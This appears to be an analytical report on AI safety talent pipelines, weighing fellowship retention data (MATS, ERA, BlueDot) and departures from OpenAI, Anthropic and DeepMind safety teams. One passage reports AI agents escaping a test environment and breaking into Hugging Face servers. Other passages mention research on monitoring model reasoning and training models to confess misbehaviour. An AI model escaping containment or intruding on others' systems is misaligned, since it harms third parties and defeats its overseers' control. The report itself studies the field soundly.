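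The speed-up also concerns capabilities work, where success is fairly easy to measure. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare even there, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents can speed up narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, but doubt that this leads to broad, rapid progress.

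Alignment research has fewer trustworthy measures than capabilities research. Agents could have improved the reconstruction scores of Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders much faster than people did, but someone would still have had to notice that those scores were a poor guide. Direction and review are therefore probably a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research, though no one has measured either share. That would keep human experience valuable for longer in alignment.

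OpenAI's account of its own research fits this division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

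### Whether newcomers can still learn judgement

Today's senior researchers learned much of their judgement from work that AI now does. At Anthropic, a new employee might start by fixing a button that doesn't work. With experience, they would get a goal and work out how to reach it. The most senior staff decide which problems deserve attention. If Claude handles the first two kinds of task, it is less clear how anyone prepares for the third.

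*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) tested part of this with a randomised experiment. In it, 52 programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and half of them had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

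Scores depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. Those who repeatedly had it debug their code scored lowest, at about 24%, and those who delegated the whole task scored about 39%. Those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions kept most of the learning. A fellowship could therefore reduce the harm by requiring fellows to predict and explain results. The experiment covered one short session on a programming library, the kind of knowledge that goes out of date fastest. It did not test whether people learn to choose good research questions. The weakness in debugging is still worrying, because working out why a result is wrong is a large part of reviewing an agent's work.

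AI could also help newcomers learn judgement by letting them see the consequences of more decisions. In twelve 40-hour weeks, a fellow working alone could finish fewer than five of the 100-hour projects in the example above. At 28 hours each, the fellow could finish 17. That would give them 17 chances to find out whether a research question was a good one, provided that they chose it themselves and somebody experienced reviewed the choice. But 17 projects need more supervision than five, and senior researchers are already short of time for it.

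Experience seems to help people get more from AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts may give Claude different tasks, so the pattern doesn't prove that expertise caused the difference, but it is evidence against the idea that AI has already made expertise irrelevant.

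### Whether to keep recruiting beginners

Funders have to make decisions before these questions are settled. In March, Bergal (2026) argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that recruiting and training people for the field deserves far more effort. Asya Bergal works at the foundation Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds MATS, BlueDot and others and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal suggests that many people now taking jobs at research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or joining a training programme.

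One commenter objected that about half of those who start on AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI, because the models' research ability would grow faster than their own. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts across the board around 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

Another commenter replied that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, especially now that models can fill gaps in a newcomer's knowledge. The commenter added that training programmes attract very able people, who will have been using the models to improve, and that most of the benefit of people in AI safety comes from helping others understand the risks and what might be done about them, rather than from research.

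The first commenter conceded that the objection is much weaker for policy and communication, and that five years aren't necessary. But people without some minimum knowledge of the field would soon add nothing as managers of AI agents, because another agent could manage them. Mentors would also have less reason to take on somebody who can't help with their research. Elsewhere in the thread, a reply on the same theme held that newcomers often do useful work within a year, including some university students, so most training would pay off even if AI advances very quickly. (Commenters also argued about how many trainees end up in capabilities work, which would be a cost at any speed of automation.)

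The first commenter's case for recruiting fewer beginners holds only if AI models surpass people at directing and reviewing research, as well as at coding, before the beginners have had time to contribute. There must also be a better use for the money in the meantime, such as hiring people who are already trained. The case for continuing to recruit beginners depends on training being short and on newcomers learning from AI rather than merely delegating to it. Shen and Tamkin's result casts doubt on whether people who hand over whole tasks learn this way. If research matters as little as the second commenter believes, though, much of the case for beginners survives even if research is fully automated.

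The value of training a new researcher depends heavily on how long the training takes. Suppose AI makes human researchers unnecessary in either two years or ten, with equal probability. Someone who needs one year of training then has either one useful year or nine, an average of five. Someone who needs five years of training has either none or five, an average of 2.5. An experienced researcher has either two or ten, an average of six, so the one-year trainee is worth 83% as much if both are equally productive once trained.

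That percentage falls if work done shortly before a rapid takeover matters more than work done in a slower world. If each year in the fast scenario counts ten times as much, the beginner's average rises to 9.5 and the experienced researcher's to 15, so the beginner contributes 63% as much. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a funder who takes the 2028 scenario seriously should try shortening training before abandoning it. A twelve-week fellowship is much easier to defend on this basis than a five-year doctorate started now.

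## How many fellowship graduates stay in safety work?

Several estimates put the share of fellowship graduates who go on to do safety work at around 80%. These estimates rely heavily on alumni who answered a survey or mention the fellowship on a public profile. People who have left the field have less reason to do either, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

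In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of these alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Most were early in their careers, and four in five had no doctorate.

Of the 72, 78% said they were doing alignment research. These were 35 people (49%) working or interning on alignment or AI control and 21 (29%) researching alignment independently. More than a third of those who had stayed therefore had no employer for their research. Independent researchers often live on grants. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, had found short-term grants too stressful.

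One respondent (1.4%) was working or interning on capabilities, which leaves 15 people doing something else. This group could be varied. MATS quotes one alum who wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which may well be safety work, and another who had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Since the 78% covers only alignment research, the share in safety work of any kind was probably somewhat higher.

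MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%, based on five alumni, and later corrected it. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before the winter 2023–24 cohort. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one. Adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead because it would still leave out several other alumni who had also answered late.

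MATS published the three people's descriptions of their jobs. One was on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", another worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator run by the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Only the first job is plainly capabilities work. The second is a mixture, and the third person apparently meant to improve safety. Respondents chose their own categories. When a reader asked about staff on the labs' safety teams, MATS replied that they had generally ticked alignment, and some had also ticked capabilities.

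Even so, three people are 1.9% of everyone eligible, already more than the published 1.4%. The true share of alumni who would have put themselves in the capabilities category can't have been much lower than 1.9%.

### What the other 85 might have been doing

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, about 157 were eligible and 85 did not answer. Among those who did, 56 were in alignment research. Let *s* be the share of the other 85 who were also in alignment research. The share for all alumni is then

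(56 + 85*s*) / 157

| Non-respondents still in alignment research | All alumni still in alignment research |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39% (half the respondents' rate) | 57% |
| 58% (three-quarters of the respondents' rate) | 67% |
| 78% (the same rate) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither 36% nor 90% is a believable retention rate. The rate would be 36% only if all 85 people who didn't answer the MATS survey had left safety work, but many people ignore surveys because they are busy with the work the survey asks about. It would be 90% only if those 85 were more committed to alignment than the people who replied.

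The true share of alumni still in alignment research is probably below 78%, because someone who has moved to an unrelated job has little reason to fill in a form from an alignment programme and may feel awkward about it. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to non-respondents, and two of the three alumni in the capabilities category replied late. Two replies can't establish much, but they suggest that capabilities work was more common among the 85 non-respondents than among the 72 respondents. If non-respondents stayed in alignment research at between half the respondents' rate and the full rate, then between 57% and 78% of all alumni were still in the field.

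Every figure is lower if staying means having a job or internship in alignment, which excludes independent researchers. The bounds are then 22% and 76%.

Some of the people who seem to have left may be looking for work. MATS followed up with 36 fellows from the next cohort who had continued into a four-month extension, which ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them responded. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates.

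Those three groups add up to all 18 people, so everyone not doing safety work had no job. But MATS mentions one fellow who had taken a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab. Either MATS counted that person in the group with some safety-related work, or it learned about the job from another source. Joining a frontier lab was a common first choice, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

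The three unemployed fellows might have found safety jobs the following month or given up on the field. A survey taken five months after a programme doesn't show which happened, so it can understate how many people eventually enter safety work. It is also too early to count people who find a safety job and leave it after two years.

### What MATS has reported since

Before its January 2026 application deadline, MATS announced that it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Eric Dhan, of the MATS operations staff, gave the same percentage in another notice and specified that it applied to alumni who had graduated before 2025. Many of the 446 took part later, so the 80% can't be applied to all of them to estimate how many stayed in safety work.

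MATS's more recent figure, 75% for everyone who took part before 2026, includes those newer alumni. The drop from 80% could mean that people are leaving, or that recent graduates have not yet found jobs. If two-fifths of the alumni took part in 2025 and the rest remained at 80%, a rate of 67.5% among the 2025 group would bring the total down to 75%. That is close to the 61% of extension fellows whom MATS found in full-time safety work after five months, so slow job searches could explain the whole drop.

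The 78% from 2024 is also hard to compare with either figure, because the earlier question was about alignment research, while the later figures cover "AI safety/security", which includes policy and computer security. A wider category should produce a higher number even if nobody has changed jobs.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its analysis includes a table that breaks down 106 of the respondents by cohort. In most cohorts, more than 90% had a connection to an AI safety organisation, but these percentages are not retention rates.

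The employer categories overlap far too much. In one group of 18 people, 94% were at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Across all 106 respondents, the percentages work out to 101 people at a safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be in both categories. Members of a lab's safety team could reasonably belong in both, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of respondents worked at frontier labs, because MATS had found a year earlier that fellows who wanted such jobs were struggling to get them. The frontier lab category probably includes people with looser connections to a lab than employment.

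About a third of the 106 belonged to the eighth programme, which began in summer 2025, so many of them were still fellows or had only just finished, and were unlikely to have left the field yet. The groups are also small, with 4 to 20 people each. The written summary gives a range of 50% to over 80% at safety organisations, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

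### Nine fellowships together

The widest study so far covers 647 people from nine fellowships. Its author searched LinkedIn for profiles that mentioned MATS, ERA, GovAI, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell or IAPS, and concluded that about 80% of them were working in AI safety, mostly in non-profits.

This figure is not fully independent of the MATS figure, because 218 of the profiles, a third of the total, belong to MATS fellows. The rest come from programmes with quite different aims. GovAI, with 118 profiles, trains people in AI governance, Talos places people in European policy jobs, and Tarbell supports journalists. A single rate could hide large differences between programmes.

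The author used AI tools to extract people's careers from their profiles, and judged whether each job counted as AI safety without a formal definition. When asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author admitted to "eyeballing it a bit" and described the result as only a rough indication. Some of the profiles belonged to people still on a fellowship, and counting them as working in safety would raise the rate.

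Coverage is a bigger weakness. Many alumni don't list their fellowship, so the author estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of them. If the profiles cover half the alumni and 80% of that half stayed, the rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they cover a third, the range is 27% to 93%.

One commenter noted that MATS had reported 446 fellows, more than twice the number in the study, and suggested two reasons why profiles might be missing. Alumni who had left AI might no longer bother to list the fellowship, and senior safety researchers might have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The commenter thought the first more likely. If so, the study overestimates the share of alumni who stay in safety work, as the MATS surveys do, and the two estimates of 80% may agree because both miss the same sort of people.

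The study is better evidence on repeat fellowships. About 11% of the sample did another fellowship after the one they were sampled from. The share was 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS, which suggests that ERA is often a stepping stone to another fellowship. Adding up the two programmes' graduates would therefore count some people twice.

Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows and names 27 alumni who work on reducing risks from AI, at organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These are selected examples, so their share of all fellows, at most 13.5%, doesn't show how many stay in safety work. Such lists also go out of date. ERA's list places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

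BlueDot's figures imply that about 14% of the people it has reached now have full-time safety roles. This isn't a retention rate, because many people take an introductory course with no plan to change career, and the 14% leaves out anyone who took a safety job and later left it.

### Has the share in capabilities work risen?

In 2026, a member of MATS wrote in the online discussion of Bergal's case for training more people that MATS alumni hold eight safety roles for every capabilities role. The member cited long-term career data but did not define either kind of role. If the ratio covers the same alumni as the 80% figure, about 10% work on capabilities and another 10% do something else. Half of those who left safety work would then be in capabilities, compared with one of the 16 respondents outside alignment research in the 2024 survey.

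The ratio of respondents in alignment research to those in capabilities fell from 56 to 1 in 2024 to 8 to 1 in 2026, but the two ratios may not cover the same people. The 2026 ratio covers roles people are employed in, so it may leave out independent researchers. Leaving them out of the 2024 ratio reduces it to 35 to 1. Adding the two capabilities workers who answered late reduces it further, to about 12 to 1. The last adjustment is a little unfair because it adds no late answers from safety researchers, but it shows how much the ratio depends on two people.

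The 2024 numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, finding 3 capabilities workers among 74 people would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 11%.

For the study of nine fellowships, its author estimated in a comment that roughly 4.5% of fellows, or about 30 people, worked in capabilities. This counted everyone at a frontier lab who was not explicitly on a safety team, so it would include a lab's policy staff and miss people building more capable AI at other companies. The estimate is consistent with the MATS ratio. If 10% of the 218 MATS fellows in the study worked in capabilities, they would account for about 22 of the 30, and the rate across the other programmes, many of which train people for policy or journalism, would be about 2%.

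There are good reasons to expect some real increase, though. Alumni from 2022 have had two more years to move, and frontier labs have been hiring quickly. MATS has also changed whom it selects. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author, who helps run MATS, said mentors increasingly look for people who can do machine-learning research, and care less about whether applicants know the strategic arguments about AI risk. A critic claimed that half of recent participants could barely explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The author called this incorrect, but agreed that fellows now probably spend much more time on experiments, and thought this was an improvement.

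This shift could lower retention, because fellows with stronger engineering skills have more to offer a capabilities team, and fellows who are less worried about AI have less reason to turn down a job on one. But MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, so it could now choose people with both skill and commitment. Nobody has published data comparing retention rates for the older and newer kinds of fellow.

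Better measurement probably explains a good part of the change from 1.4% to around 10%, and a real rise may explain the rest. MATS could estimate how much each contributed by looking up what the first four cohorts were doing in mid-2024 and classifying those jobs as it does now. Either way, 10% is the safer figure for planning, because it is more recent and seems to depend less on who chose to answer a survey.

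### The missing measurement

All these percentages combine people who graduated at different times. To find out whether researchers are a lasting asset, a funder would need to know how many are still in safety work one year after graduating, how many after two, and so on. A funder can't tell from an overall rate of 80% how many graduates will stay in the long term.

The 80% figure is consistent with very different rates of long-term retention. Suppose the average fellow surveyed had graduated two years earlier. If a fifth of fellows never found a safety job and everyone who did stays, 80% will still be in safety work after ten years. If every fellow found a safety job but about 10.6% of those remaining leave each year, 80% will be left after two years and only 33% after ten.

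An overall retention rate is even harder to interpret when a programme is growing. If a programme loses 10% of its remaining alumni each year and has trained four equal cohorts, one a year, with the newest graduating a year ago, 77% of its alumni are still in the field. If each cohort was twice as large as the one before, the figure is 84%, because most alumni are recent and have had little time to leave. Fellowships have been expanding quickly, so their overall rates will look good while the expansion continues and fall when it slows, even if researchers keep leaving at the same rate.

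The MATS figures from different years are only mild evidence against rapid attrition. The share of alumni in safety work was 78% in mid-2024, and MATS was quoting 80% about 18 months later. If alumni had been leaving very fast, the share should have fallen noticeably. But the second figure includes two newer cohorts and uses a wider definition of safety work, and either could have hidden a decline among the older alumni.

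MATS is trying to improve its data. *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes the organisation's understanding of its impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst, due to start by December, will decide which career outcomes to record and how often, check automatically collected data, and combine old records. The analyst will also estimate what difference the programme makes, which retention rates alone can't show. For example, a programme that admitted only people with a job offer from a safety organisation would have very high retention even if it achieved almost nothing.

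Comparisons between programmes are also lacking. In the same discussion about founders, the MATS leader suggested a long-term study of the outcomes of MATS, ERA, PIBBSS and others. It would need one definition of safety work for all the programmes and a way to reach graduates who don't answer emails.

### How other careers compare

Losing a fifth of trainees within a few years is not unusual in science. In *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018) used publication records to follow researchers in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. Half of those who started in the 1960s had left their field after 35 years, while half of those who started around 2010 had left after only five. If the more recent group left at a constant rate, about 13% would leave each year and 76% would remain after two years, slightly fewer than the 80% that MATS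 reports.

That study, however, counted scientists as having left when they stopped publishing in their discipline, so an astronomer who took a job in industry counted as gone even if the work was similar. MATS counts people by what they work on, whether or not they publish. If it used publications instead, many of its alumni would never have counted as entering the field. Only 68% of respondents to the 2024 survey had published any alignment research during or since the programme, and their most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which the study would not have included.

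Milojević and colleagues also found that the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a paper, rose from 25% to 60%. Safety fellowships could produce a similar pattern, in which many people stay for a few years to help with other people's projects but few go on to lead their own. The field could then have good retention and still be short of mentors.

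Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, is in some ways a closer comparison, because many safety researchers come from it. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie informally listed 38 people who had been active in the movement about five years earlier, and judged that a little over half had since dropped out, or roughly 15% a year. The list covered Savoie's own contacts, and it tracked whether they kept a commitment to devote a large part of their money or time to doing good, not whether they stayed in a job. A safety researcher could lose interest in effective altruism and keep doing the same research for decades.

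The engineers studied by Deming and Noray show much slower losses, though from a later starting point.

| Group | What counts as staying | Share remaining | Equivalent constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% after about two years | 11% a year, if all began in safety work |
| Scientists who started around 2010 | Still publishing in their discipline | 50% after five years | 13% a year |
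| Effective altruists on Savoie's list | Still committed to the movement | About 45% after five years | 15% a year |
| US computer science and engineering graduates | Working in computing or engineering | 59% at age 26, 41% at age 50 | 1.5% a year |

The last row understates how many engineers leave, because people who return to technical jobs or enter them late offset part of the loss. It also starts at age 26, when 41% of the graduates were already working in something else and most of the sorting between engineering and other work had happened. If safety careers follow the same pattern, the heavy losses come in the first few years after a fellowship and the people who remain leave slowly. It would then be wrong to apply 11% a year to someone who has been in the field for a decade.

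## How many people leave the safety teams of AI companies, and where do they go?

Many of the field's most experienced researchers work at frontier labs, so a departure from a lab's safety team can be a bigger loss to the field than the departure of a recent fellow. The labs don't publish how many of their safety staff leave each year. The public evidence consists of one OpenAI team whose members we can partly trace, a former employee's estimate, and individual resignations and firings. In the easiest group to trace, at least seven of twelve researchers left the company within nine months, but only one of the seven has clearly left safety work.

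### Twelve authors from the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

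Nobody has published what became of all 25, but the team's first paper provides a fixed list of people to follow. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, the same problem Anthropic later gave to its Claude agents. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The paper has twelve authors, four of whom are listed as contributors in OpenAI's announcement. Tracking all twelve would cover those who stayed and those who left without saying anything, whom a count of resignations in the news would miss.

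| Latest known destination | People | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, confirmed in 2026 | Bowen Baker, Manas Joglekar | Yes |
| Probably still OpenAI | Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet | Gao yes; the others unknown |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, Pavel Izmailov | Leike yes; Izmailov mixed |
| US government, for four days | Collin Burns | Yes, but present job unknown |
| Own company | Ilya Sutskever, Leopold Aschenbrenner | Sutskever disputable; Aschenbrenner no |
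| Left OpenAI, next job unconfirmed | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest for people who still publish. In April 2026, Baker co-wrote *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released tests of whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. In January, Joglekar and three others published *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), about training models to report their own misbehaviour. Gao was first author of an OpenAI interpretability paper in November 2025.

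The only sources for Chen and Ecoffet are undated directory entries. The Org's *Yining Chen* gives the job title "member of the technical staff", which could describe almost any role at an AI company. The Org's *Adrien Ecoffet* describes research on groups of interacting AI agents and doesn't mention alignment, so the entry may be older than the 2023 paper.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and continued to work on alignment. Izmailov says on his web page that he is an assistant professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic. He is harder to classify because he lists technical alignment among his interests, but the page's highlights include contributions to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build very capable AI safely, and Aschenbrenner started an investment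 fund.

Burns, the paper's first author, moved to Anthropic and then, in April 2026, was about to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the national security risks of new models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Researchers who try to move from a lab into public service can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to skill or commitment.

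The seven authors who left OpenAI had all gone by the end of August 2024. There is no sign that the other five have left, although the evidence on Chen and Ecoffet is thin. If five of twelve remain after three years, that is equivalent to a constant loss of about 25% a year, but that rate doesn't fit any of the three years well. Projecting the losses of early 2024 forward would have led to the expectation that nobody would be left by now.

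The share still in safety work is much less certain. Baker, Joglekar, Gao and Leike were doing it when last heard of, and Aschenbrenner has moved to something else. The other seven people's present work is mixed, disputable or unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 92%. Researchers with a well-known paper also receive more outside offers than most, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary team members change employer.

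### Kokotajlo's estimate

The most quoted figure for OpenAI's losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his estimate from an interview that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is the effort to stop such systems from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 departures, or 47%, which Goldman called "nearly half". Later retellings changed this to more than half.

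Kokotajlo's figure of 14 departures is realistic. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman. Kokotajlo himself and his former colleague William Saunders bring the total to twelve, and Aschenbrenner, whom Gizmodo listed among the Superalignment members who had quit by May, brings it to thirteen. Kokotajlo may not have had exactly these people in mind.

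The starting figure of 30 is more doubtful. Kahn reported that the Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, had left in the preceding months. Adding the two leaders gives 33, not counting anyone who worked on long-term safety elsewhere in OpenAI and stayed. Fourteen departures out of 33 would be 42%, and including ten people who stayed on other teams would lower the share to 33%. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but gave no headcount, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "between a third and a half in about eight months".

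The estimate covers people who left OpenAI, some of whom went straight to other safety jobs. It leaves out anyone OpenAI hired during those months and the staff who worked on the safety of its existing models. Kokotajlo said that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

### Leaving a company, leaving safety work and changing teams

News reports of a safety "exodus" often group together events that affect the field very differently. A researcher can resign and do the same kind of work for another employer, or stay at the company but stop doing safety work because it offers them a different job or closes their team.

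The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic after three years at OpenAI, where Vallone founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. This move should be counted as a loss for OpenAI, but not as a departure from safety work.

Izmailov first moved within OpenAI, from the Superalignment team to research on reasoning. OpenAI introduced him as a former member of the team for an event in February 2024, when the team still existed. He went on to contribute to o1. Better reasoning can help safety researchers, since they can inspect what a model writes as it works through a problem, but the main effect was a more capable model. This is the clearest move towards capabilities work among the twelve authors, and it happened before the resignations that made the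 news.

The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team also began with transfers. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their organisations. The companies argued that safety work should be done throughout a company rather than in one isolated group. Critics replied that a dedicated team can more easily get resources and influence decisions.

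OpenAI's record gives the critics some support. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to the problem the Superalignment team worked on, but Kahn's sources said the team never got close to that much and managers repeatedly rejected its requests for more. Having a dedicated team therefore did not guarantee resources, but once OpenAI had dispersed its members, outsiders had no team whose budget or headcount they could compare with the promise.

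A record of where someone moved can go out of date within months. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and by February 2025 was leaving for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Fortune (2025). The start-up had not yet announced a clear product direction, so outsiders could not tell whether Schulman was still working on safety.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

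OpenAI has broken up or merged other safety teams since then. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years to do independent research and advocacy on AI policy. The remaining members joined other teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam.

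Brundage left OpenAI on fairly friendly terms. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He wanted more freedom to publish and planned to stay in the field, and OpenAI offered to support his independent work.

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026. Achiam then became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to a timeline by Gizmodo. A few days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving too. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021.

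When Heidecke left, OpenAI also changed who manages safety. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain took over safety systems on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo noted that no direct evidence supported the less generous explanation, that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to ship products sooner.

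We can't tell from a merger on an organisation chart whether fewer people do safety research. Glaese, who is now in charge of both areas, has worked on safety as one of Baker's co-authors on the monitorability tests. OpenAI has also been recruiting for an alignment team. Its job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, describes research on honesty and instruction-following, with the most promising techniques going into the company's products. But a manager responsible for both research and safety may find it harder to delay a launch than one responsible only for safety, and we couldn't detect that change by comparing staff numbers before and after the merger.

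### The firings and resignation of October 2026

OpenAI's most disputed departures were the firings of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. News of the firings broke on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

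The company and the researchers gave conflicting explanations (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

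Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Both sides describe contact with outsiders but disagree about whether it broke the rules, and OpenAI gave too little detail for anyone else to judge.

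Nothing suggests that the three intend to give up safety work. If another safety organisation hires them, the field will lose some of their time but keep their skill. The effect on people still at OpenAI could be larger. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the firings. If so, the company's remaining safety staff became less useful that week, even though nobody else left.

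David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic at the start of October. He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, also reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures don't fully answer Robinson's complaint, which was about the level of care. He praised his former colleagues as people who try to make good choices.

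### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, quit in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), Sharma said the safety team constantly faced pressure to put aside what matters most. He hoped to study poetry, so the field appears to have lost him, but not to capabilities work.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, and Josh Engels joined METR from Google DeepMind. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments and the public will not support limits on AI progress while they can't see what happens inside the companies. Benton writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to report incidents and submit to independent assessment.

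A move like Benton's doesn't change the number of safety researchers, but it does change the work. Someone at Anthropic can alter how the company trains its next model, whereas an evaluator can only examine the model and publish what the company permits. But METR works with several companies, and its staff don't depend on any of them for a salary or shares. Which job does more to reduce risk probably depends on how much access the companies give evaluators.

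Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew the most attention of any in 2026, but he probably didn't work on a safety team. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares.

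Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, writes that Coxon did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, though the headline puts all three years at Anthropic. Neither article places him on a safety team, and he reportedly did pretraining research. If so, his departure was a loss to capabilities work rather than safety work, and the safety field could gain a researcher if he now takes a safety job.

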